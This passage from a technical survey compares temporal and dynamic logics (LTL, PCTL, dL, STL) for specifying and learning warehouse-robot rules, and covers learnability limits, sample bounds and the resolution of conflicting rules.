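A cart that loses each order with probability 1%, independently of the others, satisfies the PCTL formula. But its chance of delivering all of its first 100 orders is 0.37, and if orders keep coming forever, its chance of delivering them all is 0. An owner who asks for "90% of deliveries" probably doesn't mean the LTL version.

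### Why LTL cannot express the charger rule

LTL cannot express the charger rule even with a probability in front of the formula. Suppose a trip to the charger takes 10 steps with probability 0.96 and 12 steps with probability 0.04, and the cart stays there afterwards. In one warehouse, a door just before the charger sometimes jams and causes the delay. In another, the cart sometimes has a soft wheel, which slows it from the first step.

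The only label is "charger", so both warehouses produce the same two sequences of labels with the same probabilities. Every LTL formula over this label is therefore satisfied with the same probability in both. But the charger rule holds in the first warehouse and fails in the second. In the first, which has the jamming door, the chance of arriving within 10 steps is 0.96 at the start and after one step, and 1 from then on. In the second, a cart with a soft wheel is still 11 steps away after its first step, so its chance of arriving within 10 steps is 0. The warehouses differ only in when the random event occurs, which does not affect the probabilities of whole runs.

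In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Abate gives a version of this limit without probabilities: no LTL formula means "from every point of every run, the charger can still be reached". Suppose a cart can wait or drive to the charger at every step. Any LTL formula that is true of all its runs is true of the run in which it waits forever. A second cart, whose road to the charger is closed, has only that run, so it satisfies the same formula even though it can never reach the charger.

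Computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981, can express this rule. PCTL builds on CTL but uses probabilities in place of its operators for "on every run" and "on some run". According to a diagram in lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, LTL can express "eventually forever" but CTL cannot, and both can express "infinitely often".

### "Infinitely often" in PCTL

PCTL does not share this gap on finite Markov chains, although some papers suggest otherwise. Baumgartner and colleagues, for example, say that PCTL cannot express this rule for a heated room: with probability at least 0.8, whenever the temperature exceeds 30°, there is at least a 0.5 chance that it will eventually stay below 24°. They exclude it because the rule nests F and G under one probability operator. PCTL's grammar forbids that nesting, but another PCTL formula has the same meaning.

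Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, states the general result. On a finite Markov chain,

- *a* holds infinitely often with probability at least p exactly when P≥p[F P≥1[G P≥1[F a]]] is true, and
- *a* eventually holds forever with probability at least p exactly when P≥p[F P≥1[G a]] is true.

As with end components, a run of a finite chain settles with probability 1 in a group of states that it keeps revisiting. If the group contains a state labelled *a*, the run visits *a* infinitely often, and the chance of reaching *a* again is 1 from every state in the group. Otherwise, that chance is 0. The inner part of the first formula therefore identifies the groups that contain *a*, and the outer part measures the probability of reaching one. Baumgartner and colleagues consider only policies with a fixed amount of memory, which always produce finite chains, so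 their heating rule always has a PCTL equivalent in their setting.

PCTL can also express the earlier task with the two routes, where the cart has to visit the shelves forever and never enter the stairs:

P≥0.95[¬stairs U P≥1[G (¬stairs ∧ P≥1[F shelves])]]

The formula is true at the dock if the cart takes the long route.

The result for thresholds below 1 fails on infinite chains, which a policy with unlimited memory can produce. Suppose the cart tries a shortcut that always ends on the stairs with probability 1/4 after its first round of the shelves, 1/8 after the second, and so on. The probability that it continues its rounds forever is about 0.58. But it could still take the shortcut after any round, so no state satisfies P≥1[G P≥1[F A]], and the probability in the PCTL formula is 0. A learner that explores less and less often can behave like this.

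Some PCTL formulas are true only on infinite chains. For example, P>0[G (¬charger ∧ P>0[F charger])] requires a positive chance of never reaching the charger while the charger always remains reachable. On a finite chain, a cart that can always reach the charger reaches it with probability 1. LTL has no such formulas, since every LTL formula that is true of some run is also true of a run that ends in a repeating loop.

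Because of this extra power, no algorithm can decide, for every PCTL formula, whether some finite Markov chain satisfies it. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* describes an earlier construction that turns any program with counters into a PCTL formula. Some finite chain satisfies the formula exactly if the program reaches only finitely many configurations, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

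CTL and PCTL also differ in how they treat runs with probability 0. A cart whose wheels slip with probability 0.2 at each step reaches the charger with probability 1, yet a run in which they slip forever is possible. Because of that run, the CTL property "the cart reaches the charger on every run" is false, while the PCTL property "the cart reaches the charger with probability 1" is true. CTL also takes no account of how likely a transition is. Katoen's example is a walk on an endless row of squares that moves away from the first square with probability p and towards it with probability 1 − p. The walk reaches the first square with probability 1 only if p is at most 1/2. The possible moves are the same for p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, so no CTL formula can distinguish the two walks.

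### Several conditions under one probability

PCTL cannot put two separate conditions on a run under one probability, as in "with probability at least 0.9, visit A and also visit B":

P≥0.9[F A ∧ F B]

The formula P≥0.9[F A] ∧ P≥0.9[F B] is weaker. A cart that misses only A with probability 0.1 and only B with probability 0.1 satisfies it but visits both shelves with probability 0.8.

No PCTL formula, however complicated, can test the probability that the cart visits both shelves. Suppose the cart goes to shelf A with probability x, goes straight to shelf B with probability z, and otherwise parks permanently. From A it continues to B with probability y, and otherwise parks permanently. It stays at B once it arrives. The probability of visiting both shelves is xy. PCTL can compare x, y, z, the total probability of reaching B (xy + z) and a few similar sums with fixed thresholds. It can't test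 xy alone, because a cart at B is in the same state whether or not it went through A.

Any PCTL formula contains finitely many thresholds, so we can choose numbers for which xy is exactly 0.9 and none of the other quantities lies on a threshold. A tiny reduction in y then breaks the rule but doesn't change the formula's truth value, so the formula doesn't express the rule.

A designer can get around this by adding memory to the state, as with the crossing rule. If a label "both" becomes true once the cart has visited A and B, the rule is P≥0.9[F both].

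PCTL\*, which allows LTL formulas inside P, removes the restriction within the logic. Those formulas can contain further probability operators, so PCTL\* contains both PCTL and LTL with a probability in front, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out. For example, it can combine the two shelves with the charger rule:

P≥0.9[F A ∧ F B ∧ G P≥0.95[F≤10 charger]]

In PCTL\*, repeated "next" operators can replace a time limit, as in LTL. Each probability threshold must be a fixed number, so PCTL\* cannot directly compare two unknown probabilities.

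Bordais and colleagues extend PCTL with such comparisons. One of their formulas requires that the chance of reaching a good state within 5 steps is always at least twice the chance of reaching a bad state within 10. A warehouse owner could use the same kind of formula to require that deliveries to two neighbourhoods have almost equal chances of arriving on time. Their algorithm for deterministic policies also works for these formulas, provided that every inner condition has a step limit.

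The same extension can express the rule about both shelves. The chance of visiting A and B is the chance of visiting A, plus the chance of visiting B, minus the chance of visiting at least one of them:

P[F A] + P[F B] − P[F (A ∨ B)] ≥ 0.9

Each of the three terms is an ordinary PCTL probability.

### Numbers, motion and the missing infinite run in dL

LTL and PCTL formulas use labels from a separately described model, whereas a dL formula contains the program it is about, so dL has no simple ranking against the other two.

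dL has quantifiers over real numbers, which LTL and PCTL lack. Platzer's example ∀x ∃v [car] P means that for every starting position there is a starting speed from which the car always ends up in a state where P is true. A proof covers all values of the variables, while a PCTL checker works on one chain with fixed probabilities. dL can also relate two programs. The formula [old] safe → [new] safe means that the new controller is safe wherever the old one was, which an engineer might want to prove before a software update.

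The usual safety formula also covers what happens between two decisions, because a run of the program may end at any moment during the motion. Suppose the cart starts at 0 m, drives at 2 m/s, decides once per second, and must stay out of the zone between 0.9 m and 1.1 m. The cart is outside the zone at the start and end of the cycle, at 0 m and 2 m, but the safety formula is false because one run ends after half a second, when the cart is at 1 m.

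This coverage depends on how the engineer writes the program. If the test ?t = 1 follows the plant, dL discards every run that stops partway through a cycle. The engineer could then prove that the cart never enters the zone, even though the cart drives through it.

The shelf rule is harder to express because every run of a dL program is finite. The formula in the table means that wherever the cart is, it *can* still get to each shelf, so a cart that parks forever but could drive on satisfies the formula.

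An engineer can instead add a clock c that restarts at every visit to shelf A, and prove [cart] c ≤ 600. The cart then never goes more than 600 seconds without visiting the shelf. This requirement is stricter than "again and again", which has no deadline. The engineer must also prove that time can always continue, because a model that discards every run at the 600-second mark would satisfy the formula too.

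In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer describes several extensions:

- A temporal extension adds operators for what happens during a program run. With an "always" after the box, the earlier formula [x := 1 ; x := 0] x = 0 becomes false.
- A distributed extension allows any number of interacting agents, so one proof could cover a warehouse with any number of carts.
- A stochastic extension adds random jumps and random disturbances to the motion. Formulas then have values that depend on chance instead of being simply true or false.

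The stochastic extension would suit a braking rule that accepts a small risk, but the learning methods described earlier do not use it. Feng and colleagues keep their proof in ordinary dL and use statistics outside the logic to limit the chance that the proof's assumptions are wrong.

### Counting and comparing runs

LTL can't express the rule that the cart must never have made more deliveries than it has received orders, if the number of open orders has no limit. A deterministic automaton for such a formula would have some number m of states, so at least two order counts between 0 and m, say i and a larger number j, would leave it in the same state. If j deliveries follow, the automaton must accept both runs or reject both, although the run with i orders breaks the rule and the run with j orders keeps it.

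Like LTL, PCTL can't express the rule that deliveries never exceed orders. When nothing in the model is random, every probability is 0 or 1, and a PCTL formula reduces to an LTL formula. The rule is easy to write in dL, using a program that counts orders and deliveries in two variables and a formula stating that the delivery count never exceeds the order count.

Rules about secrecy compare runs with each other. For example, an observer who watches the cart's route should not be able to infer whether the cart is carrying medicine. A single run can't violate this rule, because checking it requires comparing the routes of runs with and without medicine. If chance affects the route, each route must be equally probable with and without medicine.

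None of the three basic logics has a direct way to write that. LTL judges one run at a time, PCTL compares a probability only with a fixed number, and dL has no probabilities. (Without chance, a dL program could run two copies of the cart, one after the other, and compare their final states.)

Researchers have developed hyperlogics for such comparisons. Bordais and colleagues mention HyperPCTL and PHL, and PHL contains PCTL\*. For both logics, it is undecidable whether a suitable history-dependent policy exists, but the problem becomes decidable if policies must be memoryless and deterministic.

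### Measurements and data in temporal formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces labels with inequalities over real-valued measurements and adds time intervals to its operators. The braking rule becomes G (d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0), so the formula includes the physics. "Reach the charger within 30 seconds" becomes F[0,30] charger, however many observations the agent makes in that time. LTL counts steps, so it can express a deadline in seconds only if the steps have known lengths.

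STL also has a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. If the cart's clearance always exceeds its braking distance by at least 0.5 m, the braking rule has a score of at least 0.5. The score depends on the whole run, so an agent that receives it as a reward needs a record of the past.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, replace that record with a list of clocks. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. Each time a rule with a deadline takes effect, the automaton creates a copy of itself with a new clock. The list of copies is the agent's memory, and the agent's reward depends on how many copies are in accepting states.

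The experiments used five simulated control tasks, including a cart that balances a pole and several robot arms. The agent had to move a measured position above 3 and later below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps after each visit to an outer region. Agents with the list of clocks learned to satisfy the harder version always or almost always. Agents that learned from the robustness score did much worse, whether they received up to 500 past observations or used a recurrent neural network as memory.

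These results support using the clocks as memory, but they don't test what STL adds to LTL. The deadline was measured in steps, so an LTL formula with 30 nested "next" operators could have expressed it.

The accompanying theorem is also narrow. It guarantees that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected return is 1, the maximum. That return requires the full reward at every step from the start, which is impossible when the agent must first travel to a target. Bozkurt and colleagues also note that the memory is finite. Each open deadline may need its own clock, and the experiments allowed 50, so a cart with 80 open orders, each with a deadline, could exceed the limit.

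Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) give STL a smaller role in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. They design the reward machine (a finite-state machine that outputs rewards) by hand and use STL formulas to trigger its transitions. In one task, a cart with a balanced pole must go to region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The reward per step is 1 at first, 2 after the cart reaches A, and 10 in B.

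Some agents stopped after A and kept collecting 2 points per step. The researchers therefore added a formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this formula, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some had levelled off at about 800 without it. A designer has to notice how agents get stuck before writing such a formula. The hand-picked rewards of 1, 2 and 10 also bring back the problem that temporal logic was supposed to avoid.

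Other rules depend on data as well as measurements. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs in which first-order logic formulas can replace labels. One formula for a warehouse robot requires the robot to be within a certain distance of an object whose ID is "H123" and whose weight is below 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the formula at each step, so nobody has to program a separate label for every task.

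The full logic can also compare a variable's present value with its next one, as in "the battery level never rises between two steps". This makes the logic undecidable, and Olivieri and colleagues leave it out. The remaining logic translates into ordinary LTL for finite runs, with one label for each first-order formula, so it can express more about a single moment but nothing new about the order of events.

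The numbers in the formula also help in training, because after a failed attempt the learner can treat the place it reached as the goal. In a simulated parking task, Olivieri and colleagues combined this with a method that replays each experience from every state of the automaton. On the hardest version of the task, only the combination learned a successful policy.

These logics can express the braking rule without a hand-written label, but the rule is still checked only when the agent makes an observation. Checking it between observations requires a model of the motion, as in dL. Their formulas also cannot contain a probability operator, so of the logics applied to the cart's list, only PCTL and its extensions can express the charger rule.

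### Counting the rules in real rule books

The rules people want agents to follow determine which of these differences matter in practice. The published experiments are poor evidence of what those rules are, because the researchers chose tasks that their own methods could handle. Most of these tasks are to avoid something, reach something, visit places in order or repeat a route.

Counting how many rules in existing rule books each logic can express would be better evidence. Researchers could take a traffic code, a warehouse safety manual and an aviation standard, and record which logics express each rule exactly. Duties that begin only after a breach, such as reporting a collision, would need a separate category. At least two people should classify every rule independently, because one reader may treat "keep a safe distance" as a simple label and another as a claim about motion.

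If almost all the rules concerned forbidden states and the order of events, there would be little reason to use nested probabilities, which make synthesis undecidable. If many rules limited a risk at every moment, LTL would be the wrong language for them. If a large share concerned speeds and distances, dL or STL would be a better fit.

The count would also show how often rule books need "infinitely often", the condition that requires Büchi automata and makes rewards for LTL difficult to design. A manual is more likely to require an inspection every 30 days than "again and again", and a finite run is enough to show that someone has missed a deadline.

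## What can be guaranteed after finitely many observations

A deadline also makes a rule easier to learn. If the cart must reach the charger within 10 steps, every attempt has a clear result by then. If it only has to get there eventually, an attempt that hasn't reached the charger yet may still succeed. Yang and colleagues proved that this difference determines which LTL rules an agent can learn with a guarantee in an unknown environment.

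A PAC guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the optimum. The number of samples must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same polynomial must work in every environment. By the theorem, such a learner exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps H is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

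"Stay off the stairs for the next 100 steps" is finitary, unlike the first three rules on the cart's list, which concern the stairs, the crossings and the shelves.

### Two warehouses that look alike

The proof uses two environments that a learner can hardly tell apart. Suppose the cart waits at a junction with a green and a blue button, and its task is to reach the charger eventually. In one warehouse, each press of the green button opens a gate to the charger with probability p, and each press of the blue button opens a gate to the stairs with the same probability. The cart can't return from the stairs. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other warehouse, the buttons are swapped. In both, a cart that knows the correct button reaches the charger with probability 1.

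Until a gate opens, the two warehouses produce the same observations. The chance that a gate opens within N presses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.0001, the chance of telling the warehouses apart within 1,000 presses is only about 9.5%.

A compromise between the buttons doesn't help. Whichever press finally opens a gate, it sends the cart to the charger in one warehouse and to the stairs in the other. For every policy, the success probabilities in the two warehouses therefore add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough for both, so a learner that has seen no gate open fails at least half the time in at least one of them. This gives a lower bound on the number of samples:

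N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

| p | Chance that 1,000 presses open a gate | Samples needed for δ = 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 160 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 16,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 161,000 |

Both warehouses have the same few states and actions for every p, so any number of samples that depends only on the states, the actions, ε and δ is too small for some p. A better simulator would not change this, because the proof also covers learners that can start in any state and try any action.

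Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by showing that each has a run that repeats a pattern forever, where a different continuation after any number of repetitions could still change whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, a cart that circles the aisle forever obeys "never enter the stairs", but it could break the rule after any round. A cart that waits forever violates "eventually reach the charger", though it could still go there at any time. They then choose the labels to match such a run, which turns the formula into the problem with the two gates.

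For finitary formulas, a learner can give a reward of 1 to each run that satisfies the formula within H steps and use an existing PAC algorithm for rewards with a fixed horizon. The bound on the number of samples can still be large, because it contains the fourth power of H and also grows with the size of the automaton.

### A related result for safety rules

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules as a class. In their example, translated to the warehouse, the cart must never touch the stairs and can either stay in the aisle or move permanently to a loading bay. One place is safe, but in the other each step carries a tiny risk of rolling onto the stairs. If that risk is 0.0001, a learner that takes 1,000 steps there has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident,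 even though a cart that stays there forever is certain to roll onto the stairs eventually.

Alur and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of robustness. A small error in a transition probability changes a discounted reward only slightly, but it can change a satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. The theorem by Yang and colleagues is stronger because it applies to each non-finitary formula separately, and so establishes the exact boundary.

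Both results still apply to the LTL reward designs described earlier, because the values of ζ or γ that those designs need depend on the unknown probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learners, each pairing one of five such reward designs with one of three standard learning algorithms. One environment was a version of the two-gate problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the other was a grid with traps and with squares where the agent could get stuck for a while. They measured how many samples each learner needed to come within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability in 90% of runs, and found that learners needed more samples as p fell.

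They describe this growth as exponential, but they reduced p by a constant factor from each test to the next, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would look exponential on that scale. The experiments confirm that the theorem applies to popular algorithms, but they don't show that real environments often contain such rare and decisive transitions.

### Changing the rule

One response is to replace the rule with a finitary one. Yang and colleagues give the example of Bounded LTL, in which every formula can be decided within a limited number of steps. Henriques and colleagues used it for learning in 2012. The designer has to choose the step limit, and a poor choice can change which policy is best. In the four-state example from the beginning, any limit below about 70 steps makes the gamble better than the patient policy.

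Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017, in which each temporal operator expires at a random time. With an expiry probability of 0.1 per step, "eventually reach the charger" means reaching it within a random period that averages about 10 steps. At the junction with p = 0.0001, even the correct button then succeeds with probability of only about 0.001. The wrong button is almost as good under geometric LTL, so the learner no longer has to find the correct one.

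This removes the hard case by making it unimportant, which is reasonable if the owner doesn't care about success in the distant future. But under the new rule, the patient policy in the four-state example succeeds with a probability of about 0.1, so the gamble scores higher, as it does under ordinary discounting.

De Giacomo and colleagues use logics for finite runs in a method called restraining bolts. The designer attaches a reward to each formula, and the agent earns it whenever the run so far satisfies that formula. The agent maximises the discounted total of these rewards. PAC algorithms exist for this objective, but the total is not the probability of satisfying the formulas.

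The guarantee comes from discounting or from a fixed maximum run length, not from the use of a logic for finite runs. If a run may be any length, "reach the charger before the run ends" is the same problem as reaching it eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats goals in LTL for finite runs as ordinary reachability goals.

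### Assuming more about the environment

The rule can stay as it is if the designer knows a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. At the junction, if that bound is 0.0001, about 30,000 presses of one button are enough to open its gate with 95% confidence.

Such a bound is easy to obtain for a simulator whose code contains the probabilities, but hard to justify for a real floor. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. In the earlier example, 5,000 steps without a fall were strong evidence against a risk of 0.001, but with a risk of 0.0001 there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no fall in that many steps.

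A learner that knows which transitions are possible still needs this bound. Suppose each button can open either gate, but green opens the gate to the charger nine times as often as the gate to the stairs, and blue does the opposite. Swapping the buttons now leaves the list of possible transitions unchanged, so the learner still has to wait for gates to open to tell the buttons apart, which can take arbitrarily long.

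Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a known minimum probability to bound the learner's *regret*. This is the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes:

R(K) = Σ_k (v\* − v_k)

The regret after K episodes is the sum of the shortfalls v\* − v_k, where v\* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k. The algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, which reduces the LTL task to reaching some states while avoiding others. In each episode, it follows the policy that would be best if the unknown probabilities were as favourable as the data allow, and stops at a deadline. The regret grows in proportion to √K, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall. The designer can stop once that average is small enough.

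Palasamudram and colleagues object that low average regret allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, a learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is otherwise perfect, has a total regret of only about √K after K episodes. Those failures matter if the learner controls a cart that can fall down the stairs.

### How fast the goal recurs

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi argue in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) that the number of states and actions is a poor measure of how hard an environment is to learn. Researchers who study average rewards already use a *mixing time*, which measures how quickly a policy's average reward settles. Perez and colleagues introduce a similar measure that doesn't require rewards, the *ε-recurrence time*.

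For a fixed memoryless policy, the ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states that it never leaves and visits each of them twice. By then, the run has visited every state that it will keep visiting forever. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all memoryless deterministic policies. At the junction, with p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 30,000 steps, so it reflects the difficulty that the number of states does not.

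Their algorithm, like Fu and Topcu's, alternates between planning and counting transitions. An action counts as known after k tries. In the model, every other action leads directly to success, so planning favors actions that are not yet known. The algorithm stops when the current policy can reach only known actions within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T as well as in the usual quantities.

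The designer has to supply T. A known minimum probability gives an upper bound on T, but this bound can be exponential in the number of states. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to visit two squares repeatedly without entering a trap. The product MDP had 12 states, and the true recurrence time was 19. The general formula gives a bound of about 22 billion for this grid, where the smallest probability was 0.2.

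The sample counts are also large. With T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and the run took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only that the policy is within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best satisfaction probability, but every policy that Perez and colleagues observed with this setting was optimal. In a second test, on a chain of states, far fewer tries were usually enough. They conclude that the theorem may require more tries than are necessary in practice.

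### Convergence without a stopping point

A learner can also do without extra knowledge if it only has to find the best policy in the limit. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could do this for all of LTL. Le and colleagues showed that one can, using their translation to average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues give a more direct method for reaching a target, and other LTL tasks reduce to this problem.

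The algorithm works in stages. In stage k it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.0001, the assumption is correct from stage 14 onwards, and each of those stages has a PAC guarantee. The permitted failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, the permitted error eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, and any policy within that error of the optimum is then optimal.

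With probability 1, the learner therefore returns only optimal policies after some stage, but it cannot detect when it has reached that stage. A designer who stops at stage 10 cannot tell whether the assumption about the smallest probability was already correct.

### The same question for PCTL

A time limit has the same effect in PCTL. The cart can estimate the probability that a given policy reaches the charger within 10 steps by making repeated attempts. By a standard inequality, about 18,500 attempts give an estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence, in any warehouse. Rare transitions have little effect, because a gate that opens with probability 0.0001 per step changes the probability of success within 10 steps by at most 0.001.

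However, no fixed number of attempts is always enough to tell whether the true probability meets a threshold of 0.95. If it is extremely close to 0.95, the estimate can fall on either side, so the guarantee has to allow a small tolerance.

The charger rule as a whole has no such limit, because its outer "always" lasts forever even though its inner part allows 10 steps. If the owner limits the "always" to 1,000 steps and accepts a small tolerance in both probabilities, a learner can test a given memoryless policy. The learner can ignore states that the cart hardly ever visits within that time, and estimate the inner probability for the others from the 10 steps after a visit.

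*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) finds a similar divide when several agents act at once. For objectives with a fixed horizon, it gives a PAC guarantee whose sample bound includes the fourth power of the horizon. Without a fixed horizon, the guarantee also requires an assumption that limits how long the process effectively lasts.

For PCTL formulas without a time limit, even checking a fixed policy from finitely many observations can be impossible. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study whether a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1, which PCTL writes as P≥1[F charger]. The usual proof assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step outside the target. In a finite model, the expected number of steps to the target meets this requirement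 if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

Suppose a cart in the aisle reaches the charger with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise stays put. We assign each location its expected number of steps to the charger, which is 1.25 for the aisle and 0 for the charger. After one step from the aisle, the average assigned number is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, exactly 1 lower.

Akshay and colleagues prove that no algorithm working from samples alone can produce such a certificate, or check a proposed one, if the number of samples may depend only on δ and the size of the MDP. The only transition that leads to the target may be so rare that the learner never sees it. The learner then cannot tell this environment from one without that transition, where no certificate exists.

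Knowing a minimum probability again solves the problem. The learner can estimate the model, compute the expected number of steps in it and show that this certificate remains valid in the true environment if the estimates are close enough. In the experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the estimates were not that close. The aisle example suggests why. If the true probability is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the average after one step is 0.875, which is still below 1.25. The certificate gives the wrong expected time but still proves that the cart arrives.

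### Why dL needs no sample count

The safety guarantee in dL applies before the agent has made any observations, because it assumes that the proved model, or at least one of the candidate models, is accurate. Data can refute this assumption but never fully confirm it. The corresponding assumption for LTL is a minimum transition probability.

Suppose the list contains both warehouses and the rule is never to enter the stairs. Each button is unsafe in one of the two models, so the shield blocks both. Fulton and Platzer's method requires an action that is safe under every remaining model, and this junction has none. If the cart could also wait, the shield would keep it safe forever, but the cart would never learn which button leads to the charger.

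So dL can guarantee safety here without any data, but it can't guarantee that the cart reaches its goal.

### Whether the worst case matters

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but it does not imply that learning fails in most of them. Alur and colleagues note that existing LTL learners often work well in experiments and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

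The experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues support this view. They ran their staged algorithm ten times on each of nine standard models from the verification literature, and the success probability of the learned policies typically settled at its final value by the second stage. Their general bound on the gap between policies guarantees optimal policies much later, from about stage 193 for a model with 10 states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. In one of the nine models, based on the dining philosophers problem (a classic puzzle about sharing resources), the policies were optimal from stage 2. The upper and lower bounds on the success probability, which the learner needs to prove that a policy is good, began to converge only around stage 16.

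Nine small models are limited evidence, and at least one of them is uninformative. In the Zeroconf model, the maximum probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal. A comparison with random policies would show how difficult the other models are.

The theorem may also be less of a concern in practice because no real cart runs forever, and a risk of one in a billion per step hardly matters to a cart that will take a million steps. But the number of test steps needed still grows with the cart's working life. If a cart takes N test steps without a fall, the 95% upper limit on its risk per step is about 3/N. Showing that the risk over a million working steps is at most 1% would therefore take about 300 million test steps without a fall. With only 1,000 test steps, a risk of 0.0001 per step would probably go unnoticed, yet it would have a 63% chance of causing an accident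 within 10,000 working steps.

Researchers could use long operating logs from real robots to measure how often this happens. They could train a policy on the first tenth of a log and check whether transitions that first appear later would change the best policy or noticeably lower its satisfaction probability. The number of transitions that occur exactly once, divided by the length of the log, estimates the chance that the next transition is new. With 50 such transitions in a log of a million steps, that chance is about 0.00005.

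The theorem would mainly limit what designers can prove if late discoveries rarely changed the best policy. But if deployed agents often failed because of transitions missing from their training data, the theorem would describe a practical danger. A designer would then need a justified minimum transition probability or a proved model before relying on what the agent had learned.

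## What happens when rules conflict or cannot all be kept

Even a designer who knows every transition probability can write rules that no policy can keep. Suppose the cart has to collect an order within 10 steps, and the only way to it is across a wet floor that will take 27 steps to dry. One rule forbids driving on wet floors and another forbids late orders:

G ¬wet ∧ G ¬late

The cart can cross now and spend three steps on the wet floor, or wait until the floor is dry and be 20 steps late. Either way it breaks a rule, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. By that measure, both options are no better than parking on the wet floor forever.

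PCTL synthesis finds no policy either if both rules must hold with probability 1. If the owner lowers both thresholds to 0.5, a policy exists, but it breaks one of the two rules at random, each with probability 0.5. In dL, no controller can keep both rules, so a shield built from both has no action to permit. The conflict may not show up in the proof, because a model that discards every run satisfies any safety formula.

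The next table compares several ways of scoring the cart's options. The last two rows add up penalties without discounting.

| Measure | Cross now | Wait until dry | Park on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of keeping both rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules broken | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Steps before the first breach | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty of 5 per wet step, 1 per late step | 15 | 20 | unlimited |
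| Penalty of 10 per wet step, 1 per late step | 30 | 20 | unlimited |

### The "best available" policy

Hasanbeig and colleagues state that their LTL learner still produces a "best available" policy when the satisfaction probability is zero. Which policy is best depends on their reward, which the agent earns by visiting accepting states of the automaton. For the two rules above, the automaton accepts until the first breach and never again. The learner therefore earns the most by postponing the breach, so it waits beside the wet floor until the order is late. After that it can earn no more reward and loses none by breaking the rules again, so it may drive back and forth over the wet floor.

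The idea works somewhat better for tasks with several parts. If the cart must visit shelves A and B repeatedly but B is closed, it still earns a reward for going to A, though only once, because it can never complete the round.

### Paying to suspend a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each rule its own automaton and a weight. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also decides, for each rule, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended rule stays in its present state, so a breach doesn't break the rule for good, but the agent pays the rule's weight. The total cost of a run is

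Σ γᵗ · (sum of the weights of the rules suspended at step t)

A planner that knows the transition probabilities then looks for the cheapest policy among those that reach an accepting end component.

The test case is a simulated vacuum cleaner with four rules: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't let anyone get injured (40,000). Penalties for breaking the rules are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot and the puddle takes three steps to evaporate, the penalty is 200 for vacuuming and 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 for waiting, so the robot waits. The robot does vacuum up broken glass, despite the damage, because a person enters the room with probability 0.125 per step, and leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.

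In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and will still be talking a step later with probability 0.8. Warning them and then never cleaning up the glass costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. But the result depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for giving up on cleaning forever would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.995, although the rules and their weights stay the same.

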